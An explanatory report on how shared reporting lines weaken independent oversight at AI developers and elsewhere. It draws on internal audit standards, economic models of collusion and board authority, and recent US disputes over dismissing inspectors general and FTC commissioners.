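# Independent oversight of AI developers when reporting lines run inside one hierarchy

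## What it means for oversight to run inside one hierarchy

Independent oversight means checking the conduct of a person or organization without depending on them. Auditors do this in companies, and inspectors do it in government. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have safety teams, committees and outside reviewers for the same purpose. Much of this checking happens within a single chain of command, where the checkers and the people they check report to the same boss a step or two up. This arrangement has advantages, since insiders know the business and can see confidential material, but it can also fail in a characteristic way.

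Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its safety team finds that the model, with a little coaxing, gives working instructions for breaking into a common type of industrial control system. The head of the team sends a four-page memo recommending a delay to the executive in charge of the product. She wants to release on schedule. She also hired him, sets his team's budget and decides what goes to the board of directors. She reads the memo, concludes in good faith that the team is being overcautious, and tells the board that safety testing is complete and found the usual sort of issues. The board approves the release.

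Nobody in this case broke a rule, and it's not clear that anybody lied. The head of the safety team could have pushed harder, but he would have been opposing the person who decides whether he has a job next year.

### The overseer, the superior and the three powers

An *overseer* is a person or body whose task is to check another's conduct and report on it or stop it. The *overseen body* is the person, team, company or agency that the overseer checks. Their *common superior* is the lowest-ranking person or body with authority over both. In the story, the safety team is the overseer, the product group is the overseen body, and the executive is their common superior.

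Three powers can make an overseer dependent: appointment and removal, funding, and control of information. Control of information covers both what the overseer gets to see and where its findings go. The safety team in the story saw everything it needed, but its report went no further than one person.

Corporate auditors have worked on this problem for much longer than AI companies have. Internal audit, a function inside an organisation that tests its controls and reports to the board rather than only to management, goes back to the 1930s. The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), published by the profession's main association, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), list situations that may compromise an audit team. These include management withholding records or access to staff, management pressing auditors to suppress or change a finding, and budget cuts that leave the team unable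 to do its job. Another example involves a common superior. The head of audit has to audit the treasury department, and both report to the chief financial officer. The IIA lists this example because of the reporting lines, although it involves no misconduct.

### Independent in what sense, and from whom

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines independence as freedom from conditions that impair the audit function's ability to do its work without bias. Since the definition concerns conditions, the honesty of the people involved doesn't answer a complaint about structure.

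Auditors also separate independence in fact from independence in appearance. An overseer is independent in fact if its ties to others don't affect its judgement, and independent in appearance if an outsider who knew about those ties would have no good reason to doubt its independence. Under ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), chartered accountants in England and Wales must apply a similar "reasonable and informed third party test" when they weigh threats to their principles.

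Independence in fact and the appearance of independence don't always match. Some safety teams would take a hazard to the board over their boss's objections and accept the consequences, while some audit heads with proper reporting lines would keep quiet. Outsiders can't observe anyone's judgement, but they can find out who signs the budget, so in practice they have to rely heavily on appearance. The IIA even sets a waiting period before a head of audit who has temporarily run another part of the business can oversee its review. An independent third party must review that part during the assignment and for twelve months afterwards, and the IIA warns that the perception of a problem may last longer.

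Calling an overseer "independent" also conveys very little without saying whom it is independent of. IIA-Australia's *Internal Audit Independence Arrangements* (2025) describes internal audit as part of the organisation but requires it to be independent of management. An internal auditor may therefore be able to oppose the chief executive, but has no standing to oppose the company as a whole. If the directors and shareholders all want a release, it goes ahead even after the auditor has informed the right people. An outside firm is not on the company's payroll but may want the next contract. A government inspector needs no contract but works for a state that may have its own reasons to want the industry to grow. A trust that can choose a company's directors may be independent of the company's managers but still need the goodwill of the company's investors.

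The ambiguity has already produced a disagreement over labels. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, classes an auditor as external if it isn't part of the organisation it audits (*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, 2024). That makes METR external. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and has done so on commission for OpenAI and Anthropic. Schuett notes that Birhane and colleagues (2024) look instead at whether the auditor has a contract with the company, which would make METR an internal auditor. Both definitions are sensible. Schuett's depends on who employs the auditor, while the contract test captures other ties, including financial ones.

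### Reporting lines and the three lines model

Companies try to get around the common superior by giving an overseer two reporting lines. The *functional reporting line* runs to whoever sets the overseer's mandate, receives its findings and decides on the appointment, pay and removal of its head. The *administrative reporting line* runs to whoever handles day-to-day matters such as office space, expenses and leave.

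The IIA wants the head of internal audit to report functionally to the board. The board approves the hiring and removal of the head of audit, the audit plan and the budget. It also meets the head of audit without management present at least once a year, though the IIA regards quarterly meetings as better practice. The head of audit usually reports administratively to a member of management, ideally the chief executive.

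The split between the two lines is incomplete. On pay, the IIA's rules have the board give *input* to senior management, which leaves management with a good part of one power. The treasury example above covers only executives below the chief executive. It more or less has to, because everyone in a company, including the people the auditor audits, ultimately reports to the chief executive. The arrangement can still work because the functional line goes past the chief executive to the board, as long as the board is a separate body in substance. But in its 2020 position paper on the three lines model (updated in 2024), the IIA observed that in some jurisdictions the chief executive may sit on the board or even chair it. The two lines then start to converge again on the person the auditor might need to report on.

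The three lines model is a widely used description of who checks whom inside an organisation. Operating staff make and deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it. Risk and compliance staff advise, monitor and challenge them. Internal audit examines the work of both groups and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) said that risk and compliance work is part of how management makes decisions, so the staff who do it are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A new version of the model, in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, replaced the earlier paper on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is the same.

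Many organisations use the model, but there's little evidence on how well it works. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of some 14,500 respondents said their organisation followed it. He found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger drop in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Critics of the model, whom Schuett also reviews, say that risk staff are too close to profit-seeking staff and come to share their attitudes, and may not realise they see only what operating staff choose to show them. The model's best-known promoter is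 an association of internal auditors, which has an interest in internal audit looking good. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that the new documents expand the auditors' role, though Protecht sells software to risk departments and so has its own interest in the matter.

The model is useful here mainly because it shows where an AI safety team sits. In Schuett's sample organisation chart for an AI company, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend) works under the chief scientific officer, among the operating staff. Schuett considers whether safety, ethics and policy teams could serve as risk and compliance staff instead, and on the whole advises against it, partly because such teams rarely think of risk management as their job. Either way, they belong to management, so even a safety team that is excellent at finding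 hazards isn't set up to tell the board that the executives are wrong.

### The layers at an AI developer

Details vary considerably between companies, but a large AI developer has some version of these layers. At the bottom, a *safety team* tests models, usually reporting to a research or product executive. An *internal advisory group* of senior staff reviews the results and recommends what to do. The *chief executive*, or a deputy, makes the decision. The board sits above the chief executive and may have a *committee* for safety and security. At some developers, a *controlling nonprofit or a trust* can choose some or all of the directors. *Outside assessors* test models or review safety practices, typically at the developer's request. *Governments* set whatever rules there are and may run tests themselves.

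The upper layers of oversight depend heavily on the lower ones for information. Non-executive directors serve part-time, and Schuett points out that they rely on information from executives, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Internal audit exists to fix this. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a head of audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer. From public information, Schuett found no frontier AI developer with an internal audit function.

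Outside assessors haven't obviously filled the gap. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that developers mostly commission narrow technical work, such as testing a particular model for dangerous capabilities. They saw little evidence that anyone was checking a company's governance as a whole, including whether it follows its own safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they handle the most serious risks, and to have the results reported to the board or its equivalent. But by Gomez and colleagues' account, it lets developers choose who does the assessing and how to organise it.

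### Tracing the powers

A reader can test any of these layers by identifying who holds each of the three powers over each overseer, then following each holder's chain of authority upward until it meets the chain above the overseen body. The chains meet at the common superior for that power, and the three powers may have different common superiors.

In the opening case, the product executive, one step above the safety team, holds all three powers. If anything, this understates the problem, because the decision to release was also hers, which made her the person who most needed checking. The chief executive is the first person above both her and the team, but everything about the team's jobs, money and findings reaches him through her.

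The table compares that case with two other ways of placing the overseer.

| | Opening case | Safety team moved under the chief executive | Internal audit with a functional line to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head | Product executive | Chief executive | Board, with input from management |
| Who settles the budget | Product executive | Chief executive | Board |
| Who decides what the board hears | Product executive | Chief executive | Head of audit |
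| Where the chains meet | Product executive | Chief executive | Board |

Changing one power in a hierarchy can leave the others unchanged. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. He suggests that internal audit could serve as a confidential contact and take the matter to the board. The board would then learn of the concern, which might well be enough, but the research lead could still fire the engineer unless the board stepped in.

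The test also covers only formal arrangements. Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence an audit function that doesn't report to them, and that staying independent is a constant struggle for auditors everywhere. So a bad result is more informative than a good one. There is a definite reason to worry if one person holds all three powers and wants the release, but the absence of such a person doesn't rule out informal influence.

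Every overseer has a superior, though, so having one is not in itself the defect. A board answers to shareholders, a regulator to ministers or a legislature, and trustees to the terms of their trust and the courts that enforce them. Adding another overseer above these raises the same question about the new one. It matters more where the reporting lines of the overseer and the overseen meet, and what the person or body at that point wants. A chief executive who expects to take the blame for a disaster has good reason to keep a safety team effective and to read its memos, but one who has promised investors a launch date has a reason to read them the way the product executive did.

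Having the reporting lines meet higher up generally helps, because people near the top have more at stake than one product. But it also gives the decision to people who know less about the model and have less time to learn. It doesn't correct for a preference that everyone shares, so the opening case would have ended the same way if the directors had read all four pages and wanted the launch as much as the executive did.

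## Why a shared superior weakens a check

It is easiest to begin with what economists call *collusion*, because they have worked it out in detail. Collusion is an open or tacit agreement by which an overseer hides what it found in return for something the overseen body can give. The opening case was less crude, since the product executive never asked the safety team to keep quiet and nobody got anything for doing so.

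The standard account comes from the economist Jean Tirole's 1986 paper "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies", which describes a hierarchy with three members. A principal owns the business, an agent does the productive work, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal, who lacks both the time and the skill to watch the agent herself. The supervisor corresponds to the overseer, the agent to the overseen body, and the principal to their shared superior.

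### The price of an honest report

The agent knows how costly his work is, the principal doesn't, and the supervisor sometimes finds out. In a simplified version of Tirole's model, suppose a workshop can make a part for either $8 or $10, depending on its equipment, and the owner of the firm wants 50 parts in either case. Without proof of a low cost, she has to offer $10 a part, because a high-cost workshop would refuse less. A low-cost workshop then makes an extra $2 a part, so its manager gains $100 in total if the supervisor doesn't show her proof of the low cost.

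The supervisor can't forge the proof, because the owner can check whatever he shows her. But he can hide it and say he found nothing, and she can't catch him, because honest searches often find nothing too. Safety testing is similar. A team would struggle to invent working instructions for a break-in, but it could easily leave real ones out of a summary.

The manager would give up to $100 for the supervisor's silence, though not all of that value need reach the supervisor. Secret cash is risky to hand over, and a favour may be worth less to the person who receives it than it cost the person who did it. Let *k*, a number between 0 and 1, be the share that arrives. The supervisor reports honestly if

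reward for reporting ≥ *k* × the agent's stake in silence.

With a stake of $100 and *k* = 0.3, the reward has to be at least $30. The owner pays $30 and saves $100, for a net gain of $70. If *k* were 1, she would have to pay the supervisor the whole $100 and would gain nothing from his discovery.

Tirole added the friction that *k* measures later, in 1992. In his 1986 paper, side payments pass without loss, which amounts to *k* = 1, and the result depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. The owner can combine a bonus for finding proof with a deduction for finding none. If the supervisor finds proof one time in ten, a bonus of $90 and a deduction of $10 average out to zero but leave a $100 difference in pay between the two reports. A supervisor who doesn't mind risk will accept these terms, and the owner prevents collusion at no extra cost. A supervisor who can't bear any risk of a loss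 needs the full $100 as a bonus, which makes him useless to her. Most people fall in between and want extra pay for the gamble. Few safety researchers would take a job that docked their pay whenever a model turned out to be safe, so the bonus-only version seems closer to their situation.

A company that pays its safety staff a flat salary sets the reward at zero, so in theory any positive *k* buys their silence. In practice, people have consciences and professional reputations, which weigh against silence as the reward does, but Tirole's supervisor has neither. His model is therefore a poor guide to how many overseers would sell their silence, but it's more useful for working out what raises or lowers the amount needed to buy it.

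### What a superior can offer

Control over pay and promotion has a large effect on *k*. A manager who wants to reward a supervisor in another department has to do it secretly. If she sets his pay, she can give him a raise or a bigger team through the ordinary channels, and he gets the full value. That moves *k* towards 1 and raises the reward needed for an honest report from $30 towards $100.

The formula probably understates the problem here. In Tirole's model, *k* can't exceed 1 because the agent pays out of his own pocket, but an executive who hands out raises is spending the company's money and can offer more than the silence is worth to her. She can also threaten reprisals. A supervisor who expects reporting to lose him a $30 favour and bring reprisals costing him $40 needs a reward of $70 to report.

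Tirole also assumes that the principal wants the truth and sets the rewards. The board in the opening case may have wanted the truth, but the product executive set the rewards. Tirole's model fits even less well when the common superior wants the release as much as the product team does, because nobody in the hierarchy has a reason to reward bad news.

The principal can satisfy the condition by raising the reward or by shrinking the agent's stake. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), a theoretical paper on how industries capture their regulators, recommends organising regulation to reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from it. For an AI developer, that might mean not tying an executive's bonus to a launch date. If her stake falls from $100 to $50, the reward needed at *k* = 0.3 falls from $30 to $15.

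Heavier penalties, by contrast, raise the stake. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, studied shareholders who rely on auditors to learn what a manager knows, and found that a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer. If exposure would cost him $200 instead of $100, the reward has to rise from $30 to $60. In their model, the harshest possible deterrence isn't desirable even when punishments have no upper limit and audits are free. Similarly, making executives personally liable for unsafe releases would give them a stronger reason to be careful, but also a stronger reason to keep the safety team quiet. Penalties may still be needed, because Kofman and Lawarree also found that auditors are useful only if the manager's liability is high and the auditors have good information.

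Sometimes preventing collusion costs more than it saves. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) describes a case where some auditors are honest and some aren't, and the principal can't tell which. She has to reward all of them for refusing bribes, even those who would have refused anyway. Suppose ten auditors each find something worth $100 to her, and only one would hide it for a bribe. Paying all ten a $30 reward costs $300 and saves only the $100 finding that would have been hidden. She does better to put up with the dishonest auditor, although the more collusion she tolerates, the less managers have to fear from an audit. But she counts only her own losses. A company that tolerated an occasional hidden finding about a dangerous model might be acting in its own interest while people outside the company bore most of the risk.

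An overseer can also agree not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to include a supervisor who accepts a payment not to monitor. They found that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up. Testing an advanced model for dangerous capabilities is often expensive, and a team that never runs the test has no results to hide.

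### Cheap insiders and costly outsiders

Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model includes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. A principal who can use both can rely partly on insiders and pay for outsiders only some of the time.

Extending the workshop example shows why even occasional outside checks help. Suppose an external auditor comes one time in four and always finds what the internal auditor hid. The manager then keeps the $100 only three times in four, so the internal auditor's silence is worth $75 to him on average. The reward needed for an honest internal report falls from $30 to $22.50. It falls further if the owner also fines the internal auditor when the external auditor exposes him. The external auditor thus improves the internal auditor's reports even in periods without an external audit.

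The weak point is the assumption that outsiders are honest. An external auditor who wants the next contract has a *k* of its own. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, environmental auditors reported more truthfully after researchers changed who chose and paid them. Real insiders also cost money. The distinction still captures a trade-off, because bringing an overseer inside tends to give it better information but also makes it easier for the people it watches to do it favours.

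### Silence without a bargain

Overseers can also stop raising concerns without being offered anything. *Capture* is an overseer's drift towards the interests of those it oversees, with or without a bargain. A shared superior can cause it unintentionally.

Fear of reprisal is the simplest way a shared superior can weaken a check. Suppose the head of a safety team thinks there's a 15% chance that a blunt memo will get him fired, and that losing his job would be as bad for him as losing $200 on the scale of the workshop example. His expected loss is $30, so the fear deters him as much as a $30 bribe would. His boss may have no intention of firing anyone, but if he never sends the memo, neither he nor the colleagues who follow his example will find out that his estimate was wrong. Some people speak up regardless, as engineers at NASA and Boeing did before fatal accidents.

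Self-censorship usually means postponing or softening a warning rather than suppressing a memo. An analyst who knows her boss dislikes vague warnings may hold one back until she has better evidence, by which time the product has shipped. Or she may change "we should delay" to "we should monitor this", perhaps because the last three people to recommend a delay spent weeks defending it. Each choice is defensible by itself, but the boss then reads a series of mild reports and reasonably concludes there isn't much to worry about.

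Shared beliefs are harder to spot because nobody is hiding anything. Managers tend to hire people whose judgement they trust, and people naturally trust those who think as they do. If one executive picks both the product team and the safety team from the same few laboratories, both teams may sincerely believe that a certain kind of attack is unrealistic, so neither tests for it. Tirole's reward can't help here, since the supervisor has no finding to report. A reporting line to the board doesn't help much either, and an outside assessor who trained in the same laboratories may have the same blind spot.

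### Three reviewers and one boss

One way to deal with unreliable reviewers is to add more of them. Suppose three reviewers examine a model and each misses a particular hazard 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases their common superior silences all three, and that in the other 90% they work as before. The hazard then gets past them in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 10.7% of cases. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once, as when two backup pumps stop because their shared power supply fails. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often superiors silence AI safety reviewers.

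Part of the increase from 0.8% to 10.7% occurs because each reviewer now fails more often, 28% of the time when silenced cases are counted. Three independent reviewers with that failure rate would all fail in about 2.2% of cases, so most of the increase comes from the reviewers failing together.

The table shows the effects of various changes to the panel, assuming that the superior can't silence the outsider and that the outsider's mistakes are unrelated to those of the others.

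| Reviewers | Hazard gets past all of them |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.8% |
| Three under one superior who silences them in 10% of cases | 10.7% |
| The same three, plus an insider who misses nothing unless silenced | 10.0% |
| The same three, plus an outsider who misses half of all hazards | 5.4% |
| Two insiders only, silenced in 5% of cases | 8.8% |

A mediocre outside reviewer helps far more than a flawless internal one. Adding more internal reviewers cannot bring the rate below 10%, and halving how often reviewers are silenced helps more than adding a third one. A company that responds to criticism by adding another internal review may therefore gain very little.

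The arithmetic is the same if the 10% represents a shared blind spot instead of an order to keep quiet, but an outsider then helps only if he doesn't share it. Assuming a constant rate of silencing is also generous to the superior, because silencing is most tempting when a finding would delay an important product, and those findings may matter most. But real superiors rarely silence everyone completely, and one stubborn reviewer who reaches the board can be enough.

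### Boards that only ratify

A finding that reaches the board still has to affect its decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board can have full formal authority but little real authority.

In their model a principal and an agent, such as a board and its management, choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and management does so with probability *e*. An informed board picks its own favourite, worth *B* to it. If only management is informed, it proposes *its* favourite, and the board accepts, because that project is worth α*B* to the board on average. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how far management's favourite also serves the board.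 The board's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of informing itself.

For example, if *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9, the board makes its own choice in 20% of cases. Management gets its way in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and in the remaining 8% neither side knows anything and no project goes ahead. So a board that could legally overrule management every time chooses only about a fifth of the projects that go ahead. The board need not be lazy or cowed to approve the rest blindly. If *B* is 100 and α is 0.6, each project it approves this way is worth 60 to it on average, while refusing gets it nothing.

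Overload and urgency make this worse because they leave the superior less time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only once the documents are finished usually have to approve the annual report. The board in the opening case had at most three weeks and did not have the memo.

Blind approval makes sense in the model only because management's preferred project is never worse for the board than doing nothing. A release that could cause a disaster breaks that assumption. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the projects would harm the board, and management can supply evidence the board can verify, an uninformed board can refuse to approve anything until it has seen evidence that rules out the harmful project. A board can therefore use its veto to extract information even when it knows very little about AI.

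That solution is attractive, but it works only if management can prove that the harmful possibility is absent. The workshop owner could verify proof of low costs, but not a report that the supervisor had found nothing. Safety evidence is often hard to verify for the same reason. A board can confirm that a model gave instructions for a break-in, but it's much harder to confirm that no amount of coaxing would produce them. The theoretical model also includes only a superior and a subordinate, with no overseer, so it can't show how much a good safety team would raise *E*.

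### Why a strict board may hear less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's "A Theory of Friendly Boards" (2007) gives a serious reason to doubt the remedy that all of this seems to favour, which is to move overseers out of management's reach and have them report to a tough, independent board. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he tells the directors what he knows, he gets better advice but also makes it easier for them to interfere. An independent board is more likely to interfere, so he has more reason to withhold information. Shareholders may therefore be better off with directors who are friendly with management.

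An executive can leave a board uninformed without lying or breaking any disclosure rule, because much of what a board learns about a company is information that executives volunteer, such as a worry about a project that may come to nothing. Similarly, an engineer may mention an odd test result over lunch to a safety colleague who works for the same boss, but not to one who reports directly to the board. Separating the reporting lines could therefore make the safety team more willing to raise problems but less likely to hear about them.

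Aghion and Tirole derive a similar result. A subordinate who knows something useful can tell his superior, which makes it easier for her to investigate. He gains from doing so only if β is greater than *e*, where β is the fraction of his own benefit that he keeps, on average, when she chooses the project, and *e* is again his chance of being informed. If β is 0.4 and *e* is 0.9, he keeps quiet. A subordinate whom she can't overrule never loses by telling her more. So when the two want very different things, a superior with a veto hears less from her subordinate than one without it.

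Whether a friendly or a strict board deals with more serious problems depends on how many each hears about and how often it acts on them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a friendly board hears about 90% of serious problems and acts on half of those, so it deals with 45% of the total. A strict board hears about only 40% but acts on 95% of those, so it deals with 38%. The strict board would deal with more than the friendly one if it heard about more than roughly 47%. Neither paper includes measurements that would show which case is typical.

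Adams and Ferreira's argument is strongest when the chief executive is the board's main source of information and wants its advice. Either condition can fail. A strict board that learned of 80% of problems through its own auditors would deal with 76% of all problems, although staff may withhold information from auditors too. And a chief executive who has already decided to release a model may not want advice on that decision, so a friendly board gives him little reason to share his doubts.

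The effect of a check also depends on whether everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model, in which interference discourages the subordinate from investigating, with models of embezzlement or tax evasion, in which closer monitoring always improves behaviour. Decisions about AI safety have elements of both. If a developer has written down which test results would block a release, releasing anyway is close to the embezzlement case, and a strict board loses little by checking. But if nobody anticipated a hazard, the board may depend on someone choosing to mention it.

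## Who appoints and can dismiss the overseer

Written rules about which test results block a release make a check easier to apply. But overseers still have to apply those rules, possibly against the wishes of someone who can dismiss them, and that power affects their decisions long before anyone uses it.

The head of the safety team in the earlier example saw a 15% chance that a blunt memo would get him fired, which gave the memo an expected cost of $30. Suppose he then sees the head of another review team lose her job a week after filing an awkward report. If he now puts his own risk at 30%, the expected cost doubles to $60. That one dismissal silences every overseer in the company who made the same estimates and whose conscience and professional pride were worth between $30 and $60. This can happen even if the executive had a good reason for the dismissal, because colleagues respond to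 the reason they believe she had.

The number of dismissals is a poor measure of the pressure on overseers. An agency that hasn't fired an inspector in twenty years may respect its inspectors, or its inspectors may never challenge it.

An executive can use the power to appoint even earlier than the power to dismiss, by choosing an agreeable overseer whom she never has to threaten. She can also fill the post with a temporary stand-in who wants it permanently and so tries to please her the whole time.

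### What each protection does

A fixed term best protects an overseer's independence if the superior can't renew it, because an overseer near the end of a renewable term has a reason to please whoever decides on the next one. But it doesn't by itself prevent early dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that in 1789 James Madison proposed having the Treasury's comptroller serve for a set number of years unless the president removed him sooner. The comptroller would have depended on the president to keep his job and on the Senate to be reappointed.

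Staggered terms protect a group of overseers by limiting how quickly one person can replace them. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, one of which ends every two years. A president who waits for terms to expire fills two seats in four years and needs eight years to choose a majority, though it can go faster because governors often leave early. Staggering achieves little if the president can fire the governors he didn't choose, which is why the Federal Reserve combines it with for-cause removal.

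For-cause removal allows dismissal only for reasons such as misconduct or neglect, so a superior can't fire an overseer merely for an unwelcome finding. This protection depends on someone else, usually a court, having the power to decide whether the cause was real and provide a remedy if it wasn't. A ruling can also come too late to reinstate the overseer. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led the Supreme Court to uphold for-cause protection for American regulators in 1935, died soon after losing his post, and his executor sued for back pay.

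A duty to give notice with reasons is weaker, because the superior can still dismiss the overseer for almost anything after telling a third party why. The notice leaves time to object, and it puts a reason on record that others can test. The duty deters superiors only as far as they care what the third party thinks.

Requiring a second body to make or approve the appointment makes it harder for a superior to install a compliant overseer. It also discourages dismissals, because a superior who fires a troublesome overseer can't be sure of getting an easier one. But this works only if the second body's interests differ from the superior's. A board full of the chief executive's friends will approve his choices, and a Senate controlled by the president's party will usually approve the president's.

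### Inspectors general and the missing thirty days

Large US federal departments have an inspector general, who investigates waste, fraud and misconduct inside the department. The idea came out of the Watergate scandal, when Congress wanted independent auditors within departments (The Washington Times, 2025). Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the president appoints the inspectors general of the main departments with the Senate's consent, and only the president can remove them. They work under the general supervision of the department's head, who with few exceptions can't stop them from carrying out an audit or investigation.

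The Act thus protects an inspector general well from the department head but much less from the president, who is superior to both. Congress never required the president to have cause for removing an inspector general. The original Act required him only to tell Congress his reasons, and a 2008 amendment required him to do so thirty days in advance. In 2020 President Trump removed two inspectors general, saying that he had lost confidence in them, and refused to explain further when lawmakers asked. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", a phrase that Law & Crime quotes from the court case that followed.

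Trump dismissed a group of inspectors general on 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* puts the number at 17. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the White House personnel office told them in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their departments then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Congress received neither the notice nor the reasons.

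Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. The government's lawyers replied that the president could remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions" (AM 920 The Answer, *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*). They pointed out that the law put the duty to notify Congress in a separate sentence from the power to remove.

Judge Ana Reyes disagreed, calling it "obvious" in September 2025 that Trump had broken the Act, but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. They had to show irreparable harm, and losing thirty days of work didn't qualify, as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported. If she reinstated them, the president could send Congress a proper notice and remove them again a month later. She also left open whether Congress could constitutionally impose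 the notice rule, and paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter*. In July 2026 she restarted it and set dates for both sides to prepare their arguments on the remaining claims.

By her reasoning, a court that enforced the law in full would have restored only thirty days. Any further protection depended on what Congress would do with the notice it should have received, and the signs weren't encouraging. Between March and May 2025 Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight, and by June two of the nominations had moved forward in Congress.

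*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages alongside the dismissals. *'A Fake and Fraudulent Watchdog'*, in Common Dreams, an outlet hostile to the administration, relays reports that a former White House budget official had joined the inspector general's office at the Interior Department. An acting head has run that office since the January dismissals. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general, said the appointment raised serious questions about independence. The office declined to comment. This doesn't prove that the new official has softened any finding, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if he had.

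Newhouse (2026) reported in September, in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*, that former leaders of the inspectors general's council had proposed changes to protect the council. The obvious way to protect inspectors general themselves is to make them harder to remove, but the Supreme Court had by then made that option much more doubtful.

### The case for letting the president fire people

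The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and Congress had allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these grounds, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her job back.

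On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that anyone who exercises part of it must answer to him. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. The Court regards all of this as executive work, so it held that the president must be able to dismiss the FTC's members at will. It overruled what remained of the 1935 decision in Humphrey's case, which had treated the FTC as something other than an executive agency.

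Defenders of presidential control see it as a way to hold officials to account. Voters elect the president but not FTC commissioners, and they can punish him for what his officials do only if he controls them. Otherwise the president and the officials can blame each other. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He also quotes Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officer up to the president and from the president to the public. On this view, government is legitimate because officials depend on a superior, which is the defect in this report's opening example.

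Roberts adds that officials insulated from the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more responsive to Congress. He cites a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices. His argument is a fair objection to the idea that an overseer can have no superior.

The argument is more convincing for officials who make policy than for those who report on the president's departments, because voters need such reports to decide whether he deserves blame. In a passage that Roberts quotes, Hamilton wanted the public to be able to discover officials' misconduct easily. He was arguing for a single president, but the same concern is a reason to have inspectors whom the president can't silence.

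In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution contains no clause on removal and that early American views were more varied than the majority allowed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she also objected that the majority had upset more than a century of practice and had no good explanation for exempting the Federal Reserve. On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that a Federal Reserve governor could stay in her post for now. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to give her a chance to argue her case.

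The decision didn't settle whether Congress may protect inspectors general from dismissal. They investigate and report, but don't make rules for private companies or sue them. Roberts distinguished the power to sue from investigative powers that may merely assist Congress, so Congress might still be able to protect investigators. But inspectors general work inside executive departments, so a court might well treat them as the president's subordinates.

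Lower-ranking officials have done better so far. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman ruled in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026) that the government had unlawfully dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of a prominent critic of the president. Civil-service law allows the government to remove prosecutors like her only for a cause related to their work, after notice and a chance to respond. *Judge rules that the DOJ illegally fired the daughter of former FBI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that he ordered the Justice Department to reinstate her retroactively and pay her for the roughly five months before she took another job. The department said it would appeal.

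A prosecutor won a remedy that eight much more senior officials had failed to get. Part of the reason is surely that the law limited why the government could fire her, so a court could restore more than thirty days in her job.

### A strong lock on an unguarded door

If Congress can't protect executive officials from removal, it can still influence who gets appointed. The Congressional Research Service suggests, among other options, that the Senate could refuse to confirm nominees, or that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners for an agency to act. Either measure can leave an agency with too few members to do its job.

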